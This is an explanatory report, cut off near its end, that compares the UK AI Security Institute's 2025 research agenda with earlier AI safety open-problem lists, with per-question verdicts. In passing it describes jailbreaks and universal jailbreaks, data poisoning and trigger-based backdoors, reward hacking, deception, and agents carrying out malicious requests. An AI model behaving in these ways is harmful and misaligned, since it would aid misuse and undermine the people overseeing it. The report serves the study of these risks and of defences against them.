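# The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 research agenda compared with earlier open-problem lists in AI safety

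## What did the UK AI Security Institute publish in May 2025?

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research organisation that tests advanced AI models and studies ways to make them safer. Rishi Sunak's government set it up in November 2023, during an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, by converting the Frontier AI Taskforce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the institute would continue the taskforce's safety research, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would keep the taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in the public sector. The institute was also part of DSIT until a July 2026 reorganisation, when the prime minister moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery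 of Government changes*).

The institute's first task was to build the processes for testing powerful new models before their release, according to the UK government's press release from the summit, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute cannot block a release, and it "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation", according to a document on the UK Parliament's website. It also cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It gets early access under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express reported in October 2026 in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The AI Security Institute's website lists a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. They do research as well as testing, and the institute publicly described that research in May 2025.

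The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, said that it set out "for the first time" how the institute's work protects national security, in a statement included in *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a briefing by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. A research agenda states the questions an organisation plans to work on, usually with its reasons and methods, while an open-problem list sets out unsolved research questions for others to work on. The two overlap because organisations that publish their plans often hope outsiders will join in, as the institute did.

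By May 2025 companies, nonprofits and academics had published many open-problem lists in AI safety, so the institute's agenda can be compared with them. The institute could have adopted a question from an earlier list with the same aim, restated it with a different aim or measure of success, or left it out. Researchers in one field often arrive at the same problem separately, so a resemblance does not prove that the institute took a question from a particular list. Showing influence requires a document or a person linking the two texts.

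### Eleven parts in two halves

The institute divided its agenda into research on risks and research on solutions. The research on risks covers six risk domains, or kinds of harm, and two areas devoted to better measurement. The research on solutions has three parts. In *UK AI Security Institute Research Agenda published*, a summary for clients of the law firm Burges Salmon, Tom Whittaker describes the agenda's logic as a sequence: what the risks are and how to measure them, what developers and governments should do about them, and how the answers reach people who can use them.

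Three of the six domains concern people who use AI to do harm. Cyber misuse covers attacks on or through computer systems. At publication the cyber team had more than 80 automated evaluations, which test what a model can do or will agree to do. Because quick automated tests tend to miss the upper limit of a model's ability, cyber and AI specialists also question the model by hand, which the AI Security Institute calls expert probing. Criminal misuse covers other crime. Dual-use science concerns the benefits and dangers of models that are highly capable at scientific tasks. The agenda defines this last domain in one sentence, and the institute states in a footnote that it will keep the details out of the document. In the introduction, the institute names chemical and biological risks among the most serious, so the omission reflects secrecy and doesn't indicate low priority.

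The autonomous systems domain covers AI systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight, or whose misuse escalates out of control. The institute borrowed methods for this work from the nuclear and aviation industries. One is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Similarly, the team takes a broad AI ability that could lead to a failure of control, breaks it down into smaller abilities, and builds a test for each. Its main example in May 2025 was a benchmark (a fixed set of tests) with 50 tasks that bear on whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. The institute gave no results in the agenda but promised them "shortly".

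Societal resilience and human influence are the two domains where harm can occur without anyone intending it. The societal resilience team studies what happens as AI spreads through the economy and public life. The topics it plans to model include widespread overreliance on AI, market instability when many AI agents interact, labour market shocks, and the embedding of AI in critical national infrastructure. The institute called this a new activity for 2025, so most of the methods are described as plans. For example, the team "will track" how businesses and individuals use AI through data, interviews and field observation.

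The human influence team was further along. It was running laboratory studies with human participants on persuasion and deception, on the one-sided emotional bonds some users form with chatbots, and on influence too subtle for its target to notice. It had also surveyed more than a thousand people about human-like behaviour in chatbots, and most British respondents agreed that an AI system should disclose that it is not human and should not express emotions. In one of the team's experiments, a player acting as detective chats with a second player and tries to work out their gender. The second player is told either to be honest or to deceive, and a chatbot can take either role. The institute wanted to use repeated rounds to measure how well a model reads human intentions and manipulates people towards a goal. It linked those skills to loss of control, in which AI systems act harmfully and people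 can no longer correct or stop them. A study of persuasion can therefore inform work on autonomous systems, so the domains are less separate than the numbered list suggests.

The two measurement areas serve all six domains. The science of evaluations team examines the tests themselves. According to the institute, AI evaluation is a young field with immature tools and no consensus on methods or terms, and researchers analyse their data, including its uncertainty, haphazardly. Part of the problem is that the most informative tests have become long and expensive, so researchers have few results to work from. The team's response is a hierarchical Bayesian model, a statistical method that treats each model and each task as a member of a larger family, so that a result on one task improves the estimate for related tasks. An analyst with only a few runs on a new test can then use earlier results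 from similar tests.

The second measurement area, capabilities post-training, exists because a model often does less in a test than it could. The team works on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. It tries different prompts, gives models specialised tools, builds agents around them and sometimes trains them further. In May 2025 the institute reported that its own agent had the best result on Cybench, a public benchmark of cyber skills, and ranked third among general-purpose agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair. Those rankings are long out of date, but they were evidence that the institute could get close to the best performance then possible. This mattered because a government that tests models with weak methods will underestimate the risk.

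On the solutions side, the safeguard analysis team works on safeguards, which are technical measures meant to stop people from misusing or hijacking an AI system. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding a separate filter that blocks harmful answers. The control team works on AI control, or how to keep a system from causing harm even if it is trying to. The alignment team works on making AI systems try to do what their designers or users intend, and concentrates at first on honesty. The institute justified the alignment work by saying that methods for overseeing or controlling highly capable systems would probably prove unreliable, so the key question for those systems becomes how to prevent them from attempting harm at all.

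According to the AI Security Institute, all three of its solutions teams write safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe in a stated setting. The teams use the weak points in these arguments to decide which experiments to run. They also test existing protections by attacking them, and try to steer outside researchers through grants and what the institute calls problem books. The agenda mentions problem books only briefly, and the problems themselves appeared in separate publications.

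### A common template, and one part read through

All of the eleven parts except dual-use science follow one template. Each of these ten opens with an abstract containing a problem statement, which describes a danger or a gap in knowledge, and a research focus, which narrows the problem to what the team will do. The team's current methods come next, followed by an example of its work and a list of future research objectives, in either order. The societal resilience and capabilities post-training parts have no example, while safeguard analysis has two. In the cyber and criminal misuse parts, the institute also sorts both methods and objectives under headings for understanding risks, running evaluations and working on mitigations, so that a reader can follow one danger from its description to a proposed remedy.

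The uniform layout lets readers compare how far along very different teams were. The cyber team had a working suite of tests, while the societal resilience team mostly described what it planned to do.

The agenda's short section on criminal misuse covers both the danger and possible remedies. The government had announced the criminal misuse team only in February 2025, to work jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. The section's problem statement raises the possibility that advanced AI could increase many kinds of crime beyond what the internet already allows. It acknowledges uncertainty about which crimes AI is most likely to scale up, what the consequences would be and which technical remedies would work.

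The central term is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other tools such as internet search. If 20 of 100 volunteers could complete a task using a search engine, and 35 of another 100 could complete it using a chatbot, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. The size of the uplift depends on the tools used for comparison. The AI Security Institute's baseline was the internet and the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only through special software. That is a demanding baseline because criminals can already find a great deal there.

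Work starts with a threat model, which sets out plausible ways particular offenders might use AI to harm British citizens. The team draws it up with the Home Office, the police and national security bodies, who know how such crimes happen now. It is meant to identify the steps where AI would make a significant difference. For example, a fraud might require writing convincing messages, finding victims and moving money, and AI could help greatly with one of these and hardly at all with another. One of the team's future objectives is to break its risk models down this way, into the most important activities.

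The team then tests models. In the agenda's worked example, the institute and its partners in government wrote a set of requests for technical help with crime. Some were explicitly harmful, and others were dual-use, meaning that an honest person might also have a reason to ask. One was for guidance on embezzling from a company without alerting its auditors. The team made the set much larger by repeating the requests and rewording them without changing their meaning, then put them to a variety of models. Another language model graded each answer as a refusal, unsubstantial or substantial.

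A high share of substantial answers would suggest that a model tends to comply with criminal requests. Because the requests are reworded, it would also suggest that the model's refusal training is fragile. A model that refuses a request in one phrasing and fulfils it in another has learned to react to wording, and a persistent user will find the phrasing that works. The institute published no results with this example, so a reader cannot tell how many requests it used, which models it tested or how often they complied. It also did not report how often the grading model agreed with human graders, which matters especially here because deciding whether an answer is substantial takes expert judgement.

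Even with those numbers, a compliance test would show only whether a model will answer, not whether the answer helps. A detailed reply about embezzlement may contain nothing beyond what an accounting textbook offers, in which case the model has complied but provided no uplift. Dual-use requests add another difficulty, because a substantial answer is desirable when the user is an honest auditor. The institute acknowledged that its evaluations so far covered only text, measured only compliance, and were single-shot, so they did not capture what a user could extract over a longer conversation.

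Several of the team's eight objectives address these faults. The team planned behavioural studies with long tasks, which would compare the uplift from models with the performance of people using internet search and grade the results against a rubric written by experts. This would directly measure the quantity named in the research focus. The team also wanted to test audio, image and video generation, for example in impersonation scams, and to examine real usage data with developers and law enforcement to see what criminal requests look like in practice. Usage data could help correct the threat models by showing some of the crimes people attempt with a chatbot, which experts can otherwise only guess.

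The results show developers where their refusal training has gaps, if possible before they release the model, so that they can make it refuse such requests more consistently. They also show government departments which kinds of crime deserve the most concern, so that they can direct police resources accordingly. The team also planned to work with the safeguard analysis team on monitoring users for malicious intent. Monitoring does not depend on the model refusing, and it may be more promising for dual-use requests, because a pattern of requests can reveal an intention that a single request does not.

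### What the counts show

The agenda's lists of future objectives are the part closest in form to an open-problem list. They contain 59 objectives, counting only top-level bullet points, and none are for dual-use science.

| Group | Part | Future objectives | Examples of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Cyber misuse | 9 | 1 |
| | Dual-use science | none public | none public |
| | Criminal misuse | 8 | 1 |
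| | Autonomous systems | 8 | 1 |
| | Societal resilience | 5 | 0 |
| | Human influence | 6 | 1 |
| Measurement | Science of evaluations | 4 | 1 |
| | Capabilities post-training | 4 | 0 |
| Solution areas | Safeguard analysis | 4 | 2 |
| | Control | 5 | 1 |
| | Alignment | 6 | 1 |
| Total | | 59 | 9 |

The five risk domains with public plans contain 36 of the 59 objectives, the measurement areas contain 8, and the solution areas contain 15. These counts are a poor guide to how effort is divided, because the teams' objectives vary widely in size. The eight objectives for autonomous systems have 14 further points beneath them, while each of the four for safeguard analysis is a dense paragraph. One of those four, on improving the evaluation of safeguards, covers realistic test environments, stronger attacks for testing defences, measurements of cost and inconvenience to users, and the theoretical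 limits of whole classes of defence, which could have been separate objectives. The AI Security Institute published no budget or headcount by team, so readers can't check the counts against money or staff.

For cyber misuse, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, the institute's agenda uses subheadings to separate objectives for understanding risks, evaluating models and developing mitigations. Of the 25 objectives in these three domains, 5 concern understanding, 14 evaluations and 6 mitigations. The institute began by testing models, and evaluations still make up more than half of these objectives. The criminal misuse objectives are spread almost evenly across the three categories, while six of the eight for autonomous systems concern evaluations.

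The objectives also differ in kind. Some are research questions that an outsider could take up, such as how AI will shift the balance between cyber attackers and defenders. Some are things to build, such as the statistical package that the science of evaluations team planned for estimating uncertainty when data are scarce. Others are duties of the institute itself. The criminal misuse team will "continually evolve" its threat models, and the human influence team will tell developers and officials how persuasive AI systems are becoming. No academic would list such a duty as an open problem, because nobody could solve it, so its absence from an earlier list is weak evidence that the institute had a new idea.

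### How the institute chose, and for whom it wrote

The AI Security Institute named three factors in its choice of research areas: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI capabilities make a risk particularly worse, and whether a research organisation with government backing is best placed to deliver a solution. These factors guide judgement without scores or thresholds, and the word "including" before them leaves room for others. The first two apply to risks and the third to solutions, so no single research area has to meet all three.

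Cyber misuse fits the three factors easily. Its research focus mentions attacks on critical national infrastructure, and a more capable model is plausibly a better attacker. Societal resilience fits less well. Overreliance on AI or disruption of the labour market could be severe and widespread, but either could come from the mass adoption of ordinary systems, without the most advanced ones. The institute gave a separate reason for this domain, saying it would concentrate on sectors with the greatest effect on people's lives, especially where people encounter AI in ways they cannot control or consent to. Consent is not one of the three factors. The domain may have entered the agenda because of the first factor alone, or for reasons the institute did not publish.

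The third factor is whether the institute is best placed to deliver a solution, which does not require it to be the only one working on the problem. techUK gave its members a stricter version, that the institute concentrates on research that others cannot do or are not doing. The difference matters for alignment and control, where companies and nonprofits had been active for years. Under techUK's version, a question that was already on another list and had researchers working on it would be a poor candidate for the agenda, but under the institute's wording it could still qualify if a government body had some advantage in answering it.

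The institute described the document as "a snapshot in time of our current research priorities". It wanted other research bodies to take up the same problems, funders to support the field, and possible collaborators to get in touch. In a launch statement reproduced by techUK, Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, said it meant to share its thinking with the wider community where possible. The document was also meant for recruits, but although the institute promised in the introduction to outline its hiring priorities, it included only a link to current vacancies at the end.

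Each of the agenda's ten lists of objectives opens with a note that it is a sample, and that the institute may add to it after consulting experts and in light of government priorities. The list of risk domains may also change. The institute was already exploring how to combat child sexual abuse material made with AI, which had no section of its own in the agenda. These caveats limit what can be inferred from an omission, because a missing question may have been on an internal list or added a month later.

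In October 2026, seventeen months after publication and three months after the institute moved to a new department, the AI Security Institute's home page still linked to the May 2025 agenda. Leung had stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 and become the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

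## What had laboratories, nonprofits and academics listed before it?

Eight open-problem lists, written at universities, AI companies and one philanthropic funder between 2016 and April 2025, give a fair picture of the questions the institute could have taken up. One has five problems and another has more than 200 questions.

### From accidents to governance, 2016 to 2021

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the earliest of the eight. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and wrote for other machine learning researchers. The paper covers only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the running example.

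Two of the problems arise when a designer gives the robot the wrong objective. In "negative side effects", the robot knocks over a vase because its objective covers only the cleaning. In "reward hacking", a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision. "Scalable oversight" concerns an objective that is right but impractical to check often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object. The other two problems arise while the system learns. "Safe exploration" concerns experiments with very bad results, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. "Distributional shift" concerns carrying habits into a new setting, such as using harsh factory cleaning products in an office.

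Amodei and colleagues chose five problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once, and ended their discussion of each with suggested experiments. For side effects, they proposed an obstacle course of vases with a new layout on every run, so that a robot could not memorise where the vases stood. They thought talk of superintelligent machines often became speculative and that ordinary systems already raised the same issues. They left privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy to other researchers. By abuse they meant people using machine learning to attack or harm others, which is the subject of three of the institute's six risk domains.

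*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) reports that the list grew out of a survey of 170 papers. The critique matched three of the list's five definitions with real cases to find parts of real failures that the categories do not handle well. Such gaps are a reasonable worry with any list compiled from research literature, since researchers tend to write about the failures that their methods can reproduce.

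*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) took up the policy questions. Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, wrote that AI safety is about how people build AI, while governance is about the institutions and circumstances in which they build and use it. He divided the field into three clusters of three parts each. The technical landscape cluster covers what AI might become able to do, how to measure and forecast its progress, and AI safety. The politics cluster covers domestic politics, the international economy and international security. The ideal governance cluster covers values, institutions and positive visions of the future.

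Dafoe did not number or rank his questions. He thought a vast range of work was needed and that researchers should specialise in what they were best at. He addressed scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who give priority to extreme risks, and asked them to prepare for a scenario in which a leading laboratory concludes that it could reach superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. He named four sources of catastrophe: robust totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and the gradual loss of values under competition. Only the danger from superhuman systems has a clear counterpart in the institute's agenda. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe called the document the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce researchers to the new field.

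In 2021 four researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI returned to the technical side. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, presented their list as a revised and expanded version of the 2016 one, and two of them, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had worked on both. They named four problems, which they divided into eleven sub-areas, each with a motivation and suggested directions:

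- Robustness is about withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks. Their example of a rare event was the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems overreacted to one another and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.
- Monitoring is about noticing malicious use and finding out what a model can do, including functions that someone has hidden in it.
- Alignment, in their version, is about stating human values in a form that a machine can pursue, and stopping it from gaming the stand-ins that designers use for those values.
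- Systemic safety is about using machine learning to make the surroundings safer, for example by repairing insecure code.

The main new sub-area covered abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, an early large language model, whose larger versions could do arithmetic without being specifically trained to. They suggested that large research groups start scanning models for hazardous abilities, and the institute began doing much the same after it was founded two years later.

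"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" expected mostly technical researchers as readers, and it took a technical approach even to the problem closest to government. To reduce the risk that institutions might steer AI badly in a crisis, it proposed forecasting software for political leaders. It supported work on policy, privacy, fairness and ethics but left it out of scope. It also cited other lists of technical problems, including research priorities that Stuart Russell and colleagues published in 2015 and a long commentary by Andrew Critch and David Krueger from 2020. The eight lists are therefore a sample, and a question missing from all of them may still have a long history.

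### The lists of 2024 and early 2025

The lists became longer once large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had become the main concern. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) identified 18 challenges and turned them into more than 200 research questions. It grouped the challenges into three categories: the scientific understanding of these models, the methods for developing and deploying them, and sociotechnical challenges, which arise between the technology and the society that uses it. Anwar and colleagues came from more than 20 institutions, including Cambridge, Harvard and Peking University. They wrote for researchers both inside and outside machine learning, because a question about economic disruption needs an economist as much as an engineer.

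Three months later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) connected the technical lists with Dafoe's subject. Its 33 authors, led by Anka Reuel at Stanford and Ben Bucknall at Oxford, collected technical problems whose solutions would help people govern AI. For example, if a government wants to limit how much computing power a company uses to train a model, someone must first invent a way to check. The paper sorted the problems by what a governing body must be able to do, such as assess a system or verify a claim about it, and by what it has to deal with, such as data, computing hardware or a finished model. It was meant for technical researchers who wanted to contribute to governance and for people who might fund them.

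In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* for outside researchers, who often asked its staff what work they could do now that AI developers would find useful later. The company's Alignment Science team asked its members to describe open problems and sorted the answers into five groups: evaluating capabilities, evaluating alignment, AI control, scalable oversight, and robustness against attack. A sixth group held two leftover topics, including unlearning, which means making a model forget something dangerous. The groups contain 14 directions in all, not counting the capabilities group, which has no subdivisions.

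Anthropic called its list "a tasting menu" and did not claim it was complete. The list included many directions that the team wanted to see pursued but had no capacity for. Anthropic welcomed outside work on evaluating most abilities, but it wanted evaluations of whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to take place in secured laboratories, in coordination with governments. The institute's decision to publish nothing about its dual-use science research is consistent with that division, although neither text refers to the other on this point.

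Open Philanthropy (2025), a grant-making organisation, offered funding for 21 research areas in its call for proposals in technical AI safety. It starred the areas it was especially eager to fund and put a dagger beside those where a proposal would have to meet a high standard. The call was written for applicants, so it usually gave the reasons for an area, the conditions a project had to meet, some optional merits and a few example projects.

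This format made the measure of success unusually explicit. To qualify under unlearning, a method had to remove information so thoroughly that an attacker with full access to the model's parameters could not recover it. The proposed test gives the attacker some of the removed facts and checks whether the attacker can use them to recover others. Jailbreaks are inputs that lead a model to do what its developers tried to forbid. Open Philanthropy cared more about ordinary inputs that accidentally set off bad behaviour than about deliberate attacks, and described the difference as one between safety and security. The institute put more of its jailbreak work into deliberate attacks.

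*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of the eight, appeared in April 2025, a month before the institute's agenda. Its 30 authors were all from Google DeepMind. The paper identifies four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks that arise when many people and systems interact. It concentrates on technical work against the first two. Its plan against misuse is to identify dangerous capabilities early and keep them from people who would do harm, through security, access restrictions, monitoring, and protections in the model itself. It ends by outlining how these measures could support safety cases, which the institute's own teams also write.

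This is the least typical open-problem list of the eight because it is mainly a company's plan for its own work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, lists it as Google DeepMind's public alignment agenda. As an agenda, it is the closest in kind to the institute's document.

### How the verdicts work

Every earlier question has an aim, meaning what its authors wanted to achieve, and usually a measure, meaning what they would accept as success. To reach a verdict, imagine that somebody answers the question exactly as its authors hoped:

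- If the institute would then have what it was looking for, the verdict is adopted.
- If the institute deals with the same difficulty, but would still lack what it wanted because its aim or measure is different, the verdict is restated.
- If the institute nowhere proposes to study the question in its published text, the verdict is left out.

Where several lists word a question differently, the comparison uses the wording closest to the institute's, which makes "adopted" a more likely label than "restated". A topic counts only if the institute proposes to study it; a mention as background is not enough. "Left out" means only that a topic is missing from the public text, because the institute kept its dual-use science objectives secret.

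Distributional shift is useful for comparing the 2016 list, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", with the agenda because the same phrase, or nearly the same one, appears in both. Amodei and colleagues used it for cases where a model learns from one range of examples, the training distribution, and is then used on another. In their experience, speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. They wanted models to often still perform well in new conditions, and to detect when they were performing badly so that they could act cautiously or ask a person for help.

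Developers usually have many correct answers to learn from during training and few or none after release. One method that Amodei and colleagues reviewed lets developers estimate performance in use without new answers, by reweighting the training examples. If p₀(x) is how common an input x is in training and p₁(x) is how common it is in use, each training example receives the weight p₁(x)/p₀(x). Inputs that are rare in training but common in use therefore count for more.

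Suppose that 1 in 100 training recordings is noisy, while half of the recordings are noisy in use. Each noisy example gets a weight of 0.5/0.01, or 50, and each clean example gets a weight of about 0.5. In a training set of 1,000 recordings, the ten noisy ones therefore carry half of the total weight. If two of the ten are unusual, the estimate can be badly wrong, and if the training set contains no noisy recordings, the method cannot account for them at all. Amodei and colleagues noted that the estimate becomes very unstable unless the training distribution is close to the one the system meets in use.

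The method also assumes that the correct answer y for a given input x stays the same in both settings, so that p₀(y|x) = p₁(y|x). Amodei and colleagues considered this assumption very strong and untestable, since checking it would require the correct answers that the developer lacks. A model could therefore fail without anyone noticing. They discussed methods with weaker assumptions, several of them from econometrics. They also discussed training on many distributions in the hope that the model would cope with a new one.

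As a test, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed training a speech system on a standard dataset so that its confidence would remain accurate on noisy and accented speech, even if its transcriptions did not. If it reported 70 per cent confidence in a set of words, about 70 per cent of them should be right. A research group could check this in an afternoon once it had the system.

The alignment part of the AI Security Institute's agenda includes an objective on distribution shift. This objective also starts from the gap between training and use, but its aim is to prevent dishonesty, since a system that was honest in training might stop being honest in use. The institute proposes online training, which means continuing to train the system while it is in use, with a suitable model to reward good behaviour. The training examples then come from the setting where the system works, which closes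 the gap.

The institute acknowledged that this remedy works only on average. A system could answer honestly nearly every time and still give a dishonest answer when it matters. Averaging over many outputs would be a simple way to avoid relying on any single answer, but the institute wanted something more robust for high-stakes settings, where one dishonest output could cause the harm.

A full solution to the 2016 problem would produce a model that performed well in unfamiliar conditions or recognised that it was doing badly. The institute would still not know whether a highly capable system was telling people what it believed, because a system can judge its own reliability accurately and misreport it. An honest system can also be mistaken in unfamiliar conditions, which would satisfy the institute's objective but fail the 2016 test. In discussing the use of AI for alignment research, the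 institute observed that an AI researcher "could be honest but wrong".

Both the aim and the measure have therefore changed, but the problem counts as restated rather than left out, because its cause is the same and the aims overlap. A system that indicates when it can't handle an input is already partly honest, and Hendrycks and colleagues put accurate confidence and honesty in the same sub-area in 2021. The change also follows from how the institute's alignment team chose its problems. *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda*, a post published the day after the agenda, explains that the team turns gaps in its safety case sketches into well-defined problems for existing fields. Distribution shift entered the agenda as one of these gaps, because it could make an argument for a system's honesty fail after release.

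### The questions side by side

The table applies the same test to 25 questions. It names each list by its lead author or publisher, and counts any list that includes a proposal for research on the question, even under a different heading. It gives the main lists for each question and may miss a brief discussion in the longest lists.

| Question | Main earlier lists | Place in the agenda | Verdict |
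|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks and similar attacks | Hendrycks, Anwar, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, Shah | Safeguard analysis | Adopted |
| Data poisoning and hidden backdoors | Hendrycks, Anwar, Open Philanthropy | Safeguard analysis | Adopted |
| Unlearning and misuse of open-weight models | Hendrycks, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy | Safeguard analysis | Adopted |
| Eliciting a model's full abilities | Hendrycks, Anwar | Capabilities post-training | Adopted |
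| Making evaluations scientifically sound | Dafoe, Anwar, Reuel, Anthropic | Science of evaluations | Adopted |
| AI control | Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, Shah | Control, autonomous systems | Adopted |
| Scalable oversight | Amodei, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, Shah | Alignment | Restated |
| Deception by AI systems | Hendrycks, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy | Alignment, autonomous systems | Restated |
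| Exploration during training | Amodei | Alignment | Restated |
| Distributional shift | Amodei, Hendrycks, Anthropic | Alignment | Restated |
| Reward hacking | Amodei, Hendrycks, Anthropic | Alignment | Restated |
| Interpretability, or how a model works inside | Hendrycks, Anwar, Anthropic, Shah | Alignment, autonomous systems, control | Restated |
| Detecting dangerous capabilities | Hendrycks, Anwar, Anthropic, Shah | Cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems | Restated |
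| Loss of control | Dafoe, Hendrycks, Anthropic, Shah | Autonomous systems, control | Restated |
| Risks from many interacting AI systems | Anwar, Anthropic | Societal resilience, capabilities post-training | Restated |
| Persuasion and manipulation of people | Dafoe, Hendrycks, Anwar | Human influence | Restated |
| Economic and social disruption | Dafoe, Anwar | Societal resilience | Restated |
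| Avoiding negative side effects | Amodei, Hendrycks | None | Left out |
| Agent foundations, or the mathematics of ideal agents | None of the eight | None | Left out |
| Whose values AI should follow | Dafoe, Hendrycks, Anwar | None | Left out |
| Bias and fairness | Anwar | None | Left out |
| AI welfare, or whether AI systems can be wronged | None of the eight | None | Left out |
| Governing computing power and verifying compliance | Dafoe, Reuel | None | Left out |
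| Concentration of power | Dafoe | None | Left out |
| Halting AI development | Dafoe | None | Left out |

Two rows, agent foundations and AI welfare, have no earlier list. Agent foundations is an older research programme, and Amodei and colleagues mentioned related work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, but thought it was more philosophical than their own. AI welfare has its own literature. The institute lists neither topic, but the eight lists by companies, academics and a funder also leave them out, so we can infer little about government bodies in particular from the omission.

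The halting row is based on a generous reading of the earlier lists. Dafoe covers avoiding or ending a race between AI developers, and a halt would be one way to end a race, but he did not give halting its own heading.

The institute names none of the eight lists in the agenda's text, and the table is not evidence that the institute took its questions from them. In that text it cites two outside papers by author, both about having AI systems debate each other as a form of oversight.

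In 2018, Dafoe thanked Jade Leung, later the institute's chief technology officer, among the people whose comments, conversations or related work had helped him, so a senior figure at the institute probably knew his list. That does not seem to have determined the choice of questions, though, because the agenda leaves out four of the eight questions that the table traces to Dafoe.

The institute's earlier work also influenced two of these lists. Before May 2025 it had helped to produce AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, and Inspect, a software framework for evaluations. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for harder and more realistic tasks along the lines of AgentHarm, preferably built with Inspect. Anthropic cited the AgentHarm paper as a promising start towards measuring the real harm from jailbreaks. Some of the resemblance between the agenda and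 these two lists therefore comes from the institute's own work, even though the lists were published first.

A question's presence on several lists is also weaker evidence of its importance than it looks, because the lists are not independent. Two people worked on both the 2016 and 2021 lists, and Dafoe also co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper. Four names in one row of the table may therefore represent fewer than four separate judgements.

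The verdicts are judgements too, and some are close. Exploration is the hardest to judge. Amodei and colleagues wanted learning systems to avoid dangerous experiments, while the institute wants them to experiment enough for training to reach its goal. A strict reader could say that the two questions share only the word "exploration" and that the agenda leaves out the earlier one. The verdict on reward hacking depends on a single phrase in the agenda, where the institute gives it as an example of what to study before trusting AI agents with alignment research.

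A row's verdict can also depend on how broad its question is. Interpretability counts as restated when the question is how a model works inside. The narrower question of whether simple tools can detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity would count as adopted, because Anthropic wanted that kind of research and the institute planned it. Splitting or merging rows would change the totals of 6 adopted, 11 restated and 8 left out, so the reasons for each verdict matter more than the totals.

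## Which questions did the agenda take over with little change?

The agenda took over six of the 25 questions with the same aim and much the same measure of success. Three concern safeguards, two concern measurement, and one concerns AI control. The institute has published research on all six since May 2025.

### Jailbreaks

Refusal training covers only some of the ways to phrase a dangerous request, so an attacker needs to find only one that it missed. Hendrycks and colleagues asked in 2021 for models that withstand deliberate attacks, and in 2025 Anthropic asked for better measurements of the real harm a successful jailbreak makes possible. The AI Security Institute took up both aims. Its staff attack protections to see whether they hold, model the harm that could follow if they fail, and share the results with developers.

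To supplement the model's own refusals, the institute also plans to study monitoring that reviews conversations afterwards, and defence in depth, which means combining several safeguards. How much the combination helps depends on whether the safeguards fail together. If a model refuses 90 of every 100 harmful requests and a separate filter catches nine of the other ten, one request in 100 gets through, provided the two fail for unrelated reasons. A jailbreak that defeats both removes the benefit. Universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests, are especially serious because an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

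Using its AgentHarm benchmark, the institute found that leading models working as agents (systems that take actions with software tools) often carried out malicious requests even without jailbreaks. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), reported that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. A separate exercise on agents with the security company Grey Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. Such counts depend on how many people searched and what they counted as a vulnerability, so they can't show whether safeguards are improving. Beaumont wrote that safeguards had improved over the institute's two years of testing. In February 2026, however, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to a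 summary on the UK AI Security Institute's *Blog*.

Anthropic cited AgentHarm in its list, and it had also worked with the institute on this question before the agenda appeared. The institute tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that block harmful exchanges.

### Data poisoning

Jailbreaks come from a model's user, but outsiders can also attack a model that somebody else is using. In data poisoning, they plant text that a developer will collect for training, so that the model learns a behaviour the developer never intended. The result may be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

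In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues wanted tools for finding functions that someone has hidden in a model. The institute aims to improve ways of detecting poisoning and limiting its effects. A tool that reliably found hidden functions would meet most of that objective.

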